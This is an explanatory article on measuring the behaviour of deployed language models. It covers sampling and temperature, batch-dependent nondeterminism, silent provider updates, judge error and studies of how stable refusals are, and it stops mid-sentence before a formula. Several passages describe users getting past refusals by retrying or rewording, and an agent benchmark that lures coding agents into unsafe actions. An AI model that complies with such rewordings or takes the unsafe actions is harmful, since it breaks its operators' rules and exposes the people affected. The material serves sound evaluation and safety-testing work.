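# Testing the behaviour of deployed language models: repeated runs, provider changes and adversarial users

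## What a behavioural test of a deployed model measures

Companies deploy large language models, which are programs that continue text, as chatbots, writing aids and customer-service assistants, and the users are mostly strangers to the company. A behavioural evaluation tests what the model does in given situations, such as whether it refuses a request for instructions for making a weapon, follows its operator's refund rules, or flatters a user whose plan is bad. A capability test measures how hard a problem the model can solve, and a very capable model can still give refunds that its operator's rules forbid.

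The tester writes test items, each a situation with a rule attached, and sends them to the system. Each complete reply or conversation is a run. A judge, either a person or another model, labels each run as keeping or breaking the rule. The test measures the violation rate, which is the probability that a run on a given item breaks the rule. It is a probability because the same system can reply differently to the same input.

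### How a reply comes about

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it with the temperature included:

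$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. The serving software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step for the next token. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are likely and "sugary" is not, and a random number determines which of the two likely words is chosen.

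Most of these draws change nothing that a tester cares about, but a few determine the reply. Suppose a customer asks for a forbidden refund and only two opening tokens have any real chance of being drawn. One begins a refusal and has logit 3, and the other begins an agreement and has logit 0. At temperature 1 the agreeing token has probability $1/(1+e^3)$, or about 4.7%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the distribution and reduces that probability to about 0.25%, while raising it to 2 flattens the distribution and increases the probability to about 18%. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the top-scoring token each time, though even this setting does not make a hosted model's replies exactly repeatable.

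The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Cohere, which sells access to its own models, states that consecutive requests with the same seed return the same tokens, but warns that model updates may invalidate the seed. A fixed seed is useful for debugging but a poor choice for measuring a rate, because repeating a prompt gives the tester the same output each time, while customers' requests use other seeds and may get different outputs.

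Testers of the newest models often cannot choose the temperature and have to sample at the provider's setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit temperature from their requests, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error if a request sets it.

The violation rate is the total probability of all possible replies that break the rule, where the probability of each reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. There are far too many possible replies to compute this total directly, so testers estimate it by running the model repeatedly and counting how often it breaks the rule. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that with a single run per item, the measured failure rate for that item can only be 0 or 1. If an item's true rate is 5%, a single run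 will usually give a measured rate of 0.

### The system around the weights

Users always interact with a model as part of a larger system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides a deployed system into model, system and surface layers. A somewhat finer division is useful for testers, because a test through the API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) reaches only some layers of a provider's chatbot.

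| Layer | What it contains | What an API test reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers that produce the logits | The same weights, if the chatbot runs the same version |
| Serving software and hardware | Chips, numerical precision, sampling code | The API's own, which may differ from the chatbot's |
| System prompt and filters | Standing instructions, classifiers that block requests or replies | The API's filters and the tester's own prompt; it misses the chatbot's hidden prompt |
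| Routing | Rules that send a request to one model or another | The API's routing only |
| Product surface | Memory, personalisation, built-in tools, default settings | Nothing, unless the tester rebuilds it |

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest matching API models. They sent identical prompts to both within seconds of each other, five times per item, with memory switched off. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of an item receive the same correctness label, was 2.1 points higher. They then tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API by adding circulated copies of the hidden system prompts and varying temperature and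 reasoning settings. These changes affected the results but did not reliably close the gap. Part of the gap may even come from differences in the model weights, because providers do not generally disclose which exact version answers in the chat window.

Six of those nine benchmarks test general capability. Differences in conduct can be much larger. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour (flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions, bad advice) through the API as in the chat interface, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. Each condition had only 14 conversations, so the sizes are rough.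 The reversal is the more useful finding, because it means testers cannot apply a fixed correction to API results.

Any comparison between channels also needs a baseline, because two runs through the same channel differ too, and that randomness could be mistaken for an effect of the interface. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared the overlap between chat and API answers to health questions with the overlap among repeated answers within one channel. For GPT-5.4, the additional clinical concepts in chat and API answers had a Jaccard index of 0.586 (concepts in both answers divided by concepts in either), which was below the average within a channel.

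A company that builds its own assistant on a provider's API is better placed to test it than an outsider testing a chatbot, because the company owns the harness. The harness is the software around the model, including the system prompt, tools, memory handling and default settings. If the tester sends every test item through the full harness, the test covers nearly everything a customer will encounter.

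A behavioural test also covers the provider's filters. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that a safety classifier blocks comes back as a normal response with a special stop reason, sometimes with no text. A script that looks only for phrases of refusal would mislabel it. If the developer has switched on fallback, the API passes the blocked request to another Claude model, which writes the reply. The measured violation rate then combines the behaviour of two models. The response names the model that produced it, and Inspect, the testing tool of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), records that name for each reply, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

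A behavioural test of a deployed model also tests its default settings. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a change from high to medium in default effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. A company that relied on the default and changed only the model name would have changed both the model and its effort setting.

### Aliases and snapshots

A test result applies to one version of a model, and a model's name does not always identify the version. A snapshot is a name for one fixed version, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at newer versions. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company updated the model behind its alias chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Someone who tested chat-latest in July and again in September therefore tested two different models.

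The format of a model's name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6, a name in the same format, is itself a snapshot with fixed weights.

According to Anthropic's page, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change even when the model snapshot is fixed, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. OpenAI's changelog for 25 September 2026 lists a fix for an image-encoding fault that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The model names did not change, and OpenAI recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets the public confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

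### The judge

The judge's errors affect the measured violation rate. If the true rate is 5%, and the judge misses one violation in ten and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, the measured rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.4%, and about three in ten flagged runs are false alarms. If the assistant committed no violations, this judge would still produce a measured rate of 2%. When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones.

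How reliable judges are depends on what they label. When Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 automatically scored items by hand, mostly answers with a known key, the human and automatic scores agreed on 98.7% of them. Behaviours such as sycophancy have no answer key. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two human graders scored the same replies for behaviours of this kind, and their scores for single turns correlated at only 0.41. Each grader agreed more with the model judge than with the other grader. This is somewhat reassuring about model judges but less so about the rubric, since two careful readers applied it differently.

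### Another draw, another version, another user

Suppose a refund assistant passes its test. The next draw may still differ, the provider may change the system afterwards, and a real customer may write something that the tester did not. People tend to lump these together as unreliability, but they are different quantities. Write $p(x,s)$ for the violation rate of system $s$ on input $x$:

- **Sampling variance** is the scatter of outcomes while $x$ and $s$ both stay fixed. The rate is constant and only the draws differ.
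- **Provider drift** replaces $s$ with a new system $s'$. The quantity of interest is the difference $p(x,s') - p(x,s)$.
- **Adversarial use** replaces $x$ with an input $x'$ that a user has worked out in order to obtain what the rule forbids. What matters then is $p(x',s)$, which may be nowhere near $p(x,s)$.

Repetition deals with sampling variance. Let the assistant break its rule in 5% of runs on some item. A single run passes it 95% of the time. The chance that $n$ runs contain at least one violation is

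$$1-(1-p)^n$$

and for 20 runs this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. So a tester who makes 20 runs still has better than one chance in three of seeing nothing wrong. To catch the fault with 95% probability takes about 59 runs.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same failure rate. If a fixed seed makes all 59 runs identical, they count as a single draw and catch the fault only 5% of the time. Routing can also make runs dependent. After a fallback, Anthropic's API sends later requests in that conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour, so test runs that branch off one shared conversation may all go to that model. The 5% must also be the failure rate on the item being tested, not an average across items. If the assistant always fails on 5 items out of 100 and never on the rest, its average failure rate is still 5%, but 59 runs of one randomly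 chosen item find the fault only 5% of the time. Testing more items would help in that case, unlike adding runs per item.

However many runs a test includes, it measures the system only as it was at the time, and the provider may change it later. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found its behaviour completely reversed. The endpoints in their study had names ending in "latest", which indicates an alias. Repeating a test over time can detect such changes, but sampling variance can look like a change. A system with a constant 5% violation rate produces no violations in about 36% of 20-run batches and two or more in about 26%. Zero violations in one batch in March and two in another in April are therefore very weak evidence that the system changed.

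Hostile users send inputs that the tester may not have tried. A thousand runs of a polite refund request would measure its 5% failure rate quite precisely, but would not show what happens when a customer invents a bereavement or claims that a supervisor has already approved the payment. Each of those inputs has its own failure rate, and someone has to think of the input before anyone can measure it. A customer can also succeed by repeating the same polite request. If they can start the conversation afresh 20 times, they have a 64% chance of getting the refund, the same as the tester's chance of finding the fault.

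## One prompt, a thousand runs: why temperature zero does not repeat itself

The same prompt can give different replies at temperature zero, even though the software always takes the top-scoring token. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The prompt was "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and the model was Qwen3-235B, whose weights anyone can download. A thousand requests at temperature zero, each for 1,000 tokens, produced 80 distinct replies. The most common one appeared 78 times.

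All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth and led up to his birthplace. At token 103, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the variety arose later, because the 8 "New York City" replies can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72. When the company replaced the routines that do the model's arithmetic with corrected versions, all 1,000 replies were identical.

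In this experiment, two replies picked at random would usually have differed, even though the model never changed. Getting a different reply on Tuesday to a prompt sent at temperature zero on Monday therefore does not by itself show that the provider has changed the model.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. The result depends on where it starts:

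$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1000 + 4 \;\to\; 1000$$
$$1000 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1000 + 8 \;\to\; 1010$$

The true answer is 1008. Three digits is fairly realistic, since bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which language models commonly run, keeps between two and three digits per number. Longer formats reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) works through two small sums, one whose result depends on the order of addition only in bfloat16 and another whose result depends on it even with 32-bit numbers. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

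A model computes each token through many long sums. On a graphics chip (GPU), programs called kernels do this work, and the order in which a fast kernel adds numbers depends on how much work it has. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Some results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms could be as large as a million.

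The batch size at any moment depends on how many other people are using the service. Their requests therefore change the rounding in the model's calculations, although none of their text enters the reply.

### Why the older explanation falls short

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the GPU's concurrent cores, which engineers had usually blamed, are not the main cause of the variation. A GPU runs thousands of calculations at once, and if each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an "atomic add"), the order of addition depends on which cores finish first. The lab accepts that this would make results vary, but says the calculation that produces a reply typically contains no atomic adds. In a test described in its post, one GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times with all its cores running concurrently, and every result was identical to the last bit.

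A server that received exactly the same requests in exactly the same batches would therefore return the same replies. The replies look random to each user because each user sees only their own request. The corrected kernels are probably the best evidence for this account, since they removed all the variation from the thousand replies while the cores still ran concurrently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports it with independent measurements. Results were bitwise identical whenever the chip model, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed fixed, except where the software used atomic operations, which is now rare. Changing the batch size could still change the output.

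All of these differences come from rounding on hardware that works as intended. In 2025, by contrast, a bug affected how software on Google's TPU chips selected tokens for some Claude replies.

### From a rounding error to a different reply

Rounding usually moves the logits too little to change which token the model picks, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. The gap between their logits is about 0.002, and adding numbers in a slightly different order can change the rounding enough to reverse it. If the model picks "butter" instead of "eggs", it computes every later token from a different text.

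In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, then repeated them at six requests per second and compared the 512-token replies. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and in some cases all 512 did. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

For a behavioural test, it matters most how often a change in the text also changes the label. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. Load alone changed the text on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but changed the final answer on only 33 and 16. Long chains of reasoning offer more chances for a near-tie between the top tokens. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study by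 Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy on a competition maths test varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, again with the top token chosen every time.

Refusals seem to be fairly robust to batching, at least in small models. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, varied the batch size for three models of one to three billion parameters at temperature zero. Under automatic scoring, 0.51% of safety labels appeared to change. A hand check of 63 candidate cases found only 17 real changes of behaviour, which implies an overall rate of about 0.16%. Many of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring software had misread. The 0.16% estimate is rough because only one person checked the cases. Kadadekar then reran 55 of the cases that had looked unstable, and 22 labels flipped with standard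 kernels but none with corrected kernels.

Models differ in how often they repeat a reply exactly at temperature zero. In Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B gave five byte-identical replies for 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

### Batch-invariant kernels and what they cost

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For the simpler operations, this means always dividing the work the same way, even when the batch is small and some cores sit idle. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab compiled a single configuration for all sizes, and the resulting kernel ran about 20% slower than the standard library.

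Attention, the step in which the model uses the earlier text, is harder to make batch-invariant because with long texts the kernel has to split the sum to be fast enough. Standard kernels cut the text evenly into as many pieces as are needed to keep the cores busy, so 1,000 earlier tokens might become four pieces of 250. At another load, the cuts would fall elsewhere. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of a piece, so it always cuts 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

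The first complete version was slow. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 short replies from the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the deterministic version, and 42 seconds after improvements to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, another widely used serving program, cut the average slowdown to about 34% within weeks. Gond and colleagues objected that a single deterministic request slows the whole batch. In their test, 11 ordinary requests ran at a total of 931 tokens per second, which fell to about 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic reply. Their alternative generates tokens with the fast kernels, recomputes them in a fixed order for the requests that need it, and rolls back to the last matching token if the results differ.

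Determinism now slows models down much less than it used to, so speed is a weak reason to do without it in a test environment. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant on their own, and that replies vary because the serving software picks a different kernel or setting as the batch changes. Fixing a few of those choices in advance gave deterministic replies at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels throughout training and serving, with minimal loss of speed.

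Both serving programs offer the feature as an option that the server's operator has to turn on, so customers who use a model through a provider's API cannot turn it on themselves. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature, lists the models on which the developers have verified it, and warns that it may reduce performance. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documents a similar option, which is off by default.

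Even then, the guarantee holds only for a single hardware setup. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* notes that the Thinking Machines kernels still give different results on different types of GPU. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that replies can also change with the number of GPUs sharing the model, and that batch-invariant kernels alone do not prevent this.

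### Repeatable is not representative

In the earlier refund example, the refusing token has logit 3 and the agreeing token has logit 0. Rounding will not close a gap that large, so at temperature zero the assistant refuses in all of a thousand test runs. If customers use it at temperature 1, about 47 in a thousand get the forbidden refund. Batch-invariant kernels would make the test replies identical character for character, but the measured violation rate of zero would still be wrong for those customers. Testing at temperature zero can also overstate the violation rate. If the agreeing token were slightly more probable than the refusing one, the test would record a violation every time, while customers would see one about half the time.

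Joshi and colleagues distinguish bitwise determinism, where the output is identical to the last bit under any load, from distributional reproducibility, where individual replies differ but the frequencies of outcomes stay the same. Measuring a violation rate requires only distributional reproducibility. They also describe semantic stability, where the wording may vary but the meaning or outcome stays the same.

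*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, unless the lower temperature is itself the object of study. Its argument is easy to reconstruct. Let the chance of passing vary from item to item, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one run per item at the normal temperature, the variance of an item's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{6}$$

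where 1/12 comes from real differences between items and 1/6 from the luck of the draw. Repeated runs average out the 1/6. At temperature zero, if the likelier outcome always wins, half the items always pass and half always fail. The variance is again 1/4, but now all of it lies between items and no number of reruns reduces it. The tester would need three times as many items to match the precision that many runs at the normal temperature could give.

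It is less clear how much a temperature-zero test misses in practice. Joshi and colleagues argue that it systematically underestimates risk, because rare harmful replies show up only when testers draw many samples and vary the prompts. Because that combines two changes, it does not show the effect of temperature alone. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Among prompts that a model answered harmlessly at temperature zero, only 0.72% to 1.40% of replies were harmful at temperature 2, a very high setting. But this excludes the prompts that the model refused at temperature zero, which are the ones a refusal test is about. The paper also found that internal signals associated with refusal were weaker at temperature 2 than at 1.

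Deterministic kernels cannot make a model respond consistently to different wordings of the same request. A deterministic system guarantees the same reply only to an identical input, and even an added comma changes the input. Joshi and colleagues report that models which looked perfectly reliable on a standard wording failed at a substantial rate on paraphrases. Determinism also means that a customer who is refused will get the same refusal if they restart the same conversation. But a customer who finds a wording that gets past the refusal can use it every time, and so can anyone they share it with.

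There is still a strong case for deterministic tests. An engineer may need to find out why the assistant paid a forbidden refund. If the failure occurs in 5% of runs, reproducing it takes 20 attempts on average, and a correct reply after a fix may just be luck. With a deterministic system, the engineer can replay the failure, remove one instruction and see whether it still occurs. Determinism also helps with regression checks, especially for changes that should not affect replies, such as new logging code. One run per item is then enough, and any difference in the text points to a fault. It helps less with a change to the system prompt, which may slightly alter nearly every reply, so the tester has to compare rates again. Determinism also lets researchers with the same installation rerun a published test and check each reply bit for bit.

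Testers who run their own server can get both repeatable runs and a representative sample. SGLang's deterministic mode works above temperature zero, where each seed gives its own reproducible reply. The tester can use the temperature customers get, give every run a different seed, and replay any run that breaks a rule. In the version Xin and colleagues tested, however, seeded replies still changed when another request in the same batch used temperature zero or a different sampling method, so replay works only if the whole batch uses ordinary temperature sampling.

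## 876 harmful requests, twenty runs each: how stable refusals are

To find out how often a model changes its decision on the same request, Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. These models are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request at temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five random seeds at each temperature. That makes 20 runs per request for each model and 70,080 replies in all. Larsen published the study in December 2025 and revised it in October 2026. The first version listed BeaverTails as the source of the requests, but the revision lists AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections.

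A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, as partial (some help, hedged with warnings) or as compliance. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all four models, and Llama 3.1 70B also judged two of them. Larsen then computed a Safety Stability Index for each request, which is the share of runs that received the most common label:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\, n_{\text{partial}},\, n_{\text{comply}})}{20}$$

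One request for copyrighted text got 2 refusals, 11 partial replies and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agree. The flip rate is stricter because it counts a request if even one of the 20 labels differs from the rest.

| Model | Flip rate | Unstable requests | Mean index | Replies that refused |
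|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 0.938 | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 0.938 | 92.5% |

These flip rates combine runs at four temperatures, which no real service does. When only the five seeds varied at each temperature, the average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Some labels flip even at temperature 0 because of the rounding effects described earlier and because the judge is inconsistent.

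More flipping does not necessarily mean more harm. In the December version, Llama complied fully in only 3.0% of its replies at temperature 1, less than at any lower temperature. Larsen suspects that the replies were less coherent and so less useful to someone with bad intentions.

The least stable requests were mostly for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics or book passages. Requests with an obvious danger word like "bomb" or "hack" were somewhat more stable, though the correlation was weak (0.18). The overall flip rate therefore depends a good deal on the mix of requests. A test of only weapons questions would probably show fewer flips. A refund assistant may also have a type of request that it handles less consistently, such as a return that arrives one day late.

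### How much of the flipping comes from the judge

Many of the flips are between neighbouring labels. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate is 24.9% with three labels (refusal, partial reply and full compliance). It falls to 17.8% if partial replies count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. A request that drew both outright refusals and full compliance flips under either two-label scoring, while any other mixed request flips under only one of them. Therefore about 4.3% of requests (17.8 + 11.4 − 24.9) drew both, which is still a real problem but a much smaller one than the 24.9% flip rate suggests.

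Scoring still needs the middle label, because marking each reply only as refused or not misses partial compliance. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology questions, found that 9 of 18 frontier models partly complied with requests that could serve either good or bad ends.

When a model gave five byte-identical replies to a request at temperature zero, any difference in their labels must have come from the judge, Claude. Larsen found mixed labels on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. So at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the judge rather than the model. The true number could be much higher, because at the same rate across all 876 requests, the judge would give mixed labels to about 51 even if the model never varied.

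The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made this worse. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two judge models changed their verdicts on repeated trials. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Two judges can also differ because one is stricter. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 replies, but most replies were refusals, so two judges assigning labels at random with the same frequencies would have agreed on about 71%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.62. The Llama judge labelled 5.6% of the replies as compliance, and Claude labelled 8.3%. Of the replies that Claude labelled as compliance, the Llama judge labelled nearly a third as refusals.

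Larsen also recomputed the flip rate using only replies on which both judges agreed, and it fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this filter also removes borderline replies where the model really did waver, so the difference doesn't show how much of the flip rate came from the judge.

Rewording the judge's instructions can change safety scores as much as changing the judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one judge model scored replies under 12 differently worded prompts, and DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in safety labels on a standard benchmark, more than any other source.

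The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three replies to each question and had the same panel of judges grade each reply three times. Variance between replies was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance between gradings. This is compatible with the earlier result, although the two seem to conflict, because regrading a reply with the same judge shows how much the judge's grades vary but not whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. A tester should check the judge against human labels once, then keep the judge and its prompt fixed and spend the remaining budget on new replies.

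*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports two runs of the same saved models on 200 prompts, each with one temperature-zero reply per prompt. In one run, a version trained by reinforcement learning gave 20 unsafe replies and the baseline gave 14, so training appeared to have made the model less safe by 3 percentage points. In the other run, the same version scored 5.5 points safer than the baseline. Grading the saved replies from one run five more times could not have revealed this disagreement, because the replies would have been the same each time. The researchers switched to eight replies per prompt for their main analysis.

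### Are three runs enough?

Larsen recommends at least three runs per request, based on a resampling exercise on Llama 3.1 8B. Larsen drew a few of a request's runs at random and checked whether their majority label matched that of the full set, which was either all 20 runs or the five runs at one temperature.

| Runs drawn | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
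| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |

The recommendation is based on three pooled runs reaching 95% agreement. The revised paper also recommends more runs at higher temperatures. Exceeding 97% agreement takes one run at temperature zero, three at 0.3, and all five at 0.7 and above.

These percentages are too high because the runs drawn are part of the set they are compared with. Five runs match 100% of the time because they are compared with themselves. If a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a request, a single run should match the majority of five fresh runs half the time. But a run drawn from the five matches their majority 69% of the time, and three runs drawn from the five match it 81% of the time. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) has a similar weakness. It reports that a safety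 score from one run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run score on a 100-point scale, and a score from nine runs only 0.9 points away, but those nine runs were among the ten.

The 98.7% figure comes from comparing temperature-zero runs only with each other, so it does not show how well a single temperature-zero run predicts what customers get at a higher temperature.

A bigger problem is that a majority label is the wrong target for most safety tests. If a model complies with a request in 10% of runs, three runs will produce a majority of refusals 97% of the time. Larsen's measure counts this as success because refusal is the usual outcome. But there is only a 27% chance that any of the three runs will show the model complying. A company whose refund assistant wrongly pays out one time in ten wants to know about those wrong payouts.

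In Larsen's data, 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. For half of these, someone who kept asking would need two attempts or fewer on average to get it. The count leaves out requests on which compliance is too rare to appear in 20 runs, and there may be many of those. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B without any jailbreak. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them in a single run at temperature zero. With 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

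The judge's errors matter a lot at this scale, though. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests that only ever get harmless replies will still have at least one flagged in 10,000 runs. So the 74.0% is probably an upper estimate unless people have checked the flagged replies.

Flip rates also rise with the number of runs even when the model stays the same, so a published rate is hard to interpret without that number. A request with a 5% chance of compliance on each run gets mixed labels 23% of the time in five runs and 64% of the time in 20. Larsen's 19.4% at temperature 1 comes from five runs, while the 18% to 28% range across models comes from 20, so they can't be compared directly.

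### Larger and hosted models

Larsen notes that the results may not carry over to larger or closed models. Several 2026 studies suggest, on the whole, that larger models' refusals are more stable, although the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

The most reassuring result comes from Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They sent 370 harmful requests to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times each at temperature zero. The wording of DeepSeek's replies differed in 98% of repeats, yet the safety label never changed for either model. With 370 requests, the true share of requests whose label changes could still be as high as about 1%. This is far below Larsen's 7.8%. Model size may be one reason, but Zhou and colleagues also had no copyright category, used two labels instead of three, and had a judge that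 agreed well with a human annotator (kappa 0.86). Rewording the requests did change the labels. Across five models, 5% to 13% of the requests that got a safe reply in the original wording got an unsafe one in at least one of four other versions, such as a paraphrase or a Chinese translation.

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four frontier models for misleading arguments, such as personal attacks on an opponent. Each model received 1,200 different prompts, five times each, at temperature 1. GPT-5.5 refused in some runs and complied in others on about 7.5% of the prompts. This happened on 1.6% of prompts for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.2% for Grok 4.3, but those two models almost never refused, so their low rates are not evidence of safety.

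Agents appear to be less consistent across runs. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents tasks designed to lure them into unsafe actions, and ran each combination of task and surrounding software four times. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack succeeded in some runs and failed in others for 132 of 824 combinations (16%). Attacks succeeded in 52.0% of individual runs, and at least once in four runs for 59.6% of combinations.

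Some refusals by hosted models are very repeatable. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) tested models on ranking search results. GPT-6 Luna refused 142 of 6,003 queries and refused every one of them again on all four retries. The researchers retried only the refused queries, so the model might also have refused some of the answered ones on another run. Refusals also depended on the order of the search results in the prompt, so a tester would learn more here by shuffling the results than by repeating the same prompt.

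### What extra runs add to the precision of a rate

In the V³AST test, individual outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol changed often, but the standard deviation of its overall rate across the four repetitions was only 0.40 percentage points. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports the same pattern at temperature zero, where 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped from run to run but the flips in each direction nearly cancelled out. An overall rate can therefore be quite precise even when the labels on single items are unreliable.

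Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the general formula for the split described earlier, between real differences among items and the luck of the draw. It treats the test items as a random sample from all the items that the tester might have written. With $n$ items and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average violation rate is

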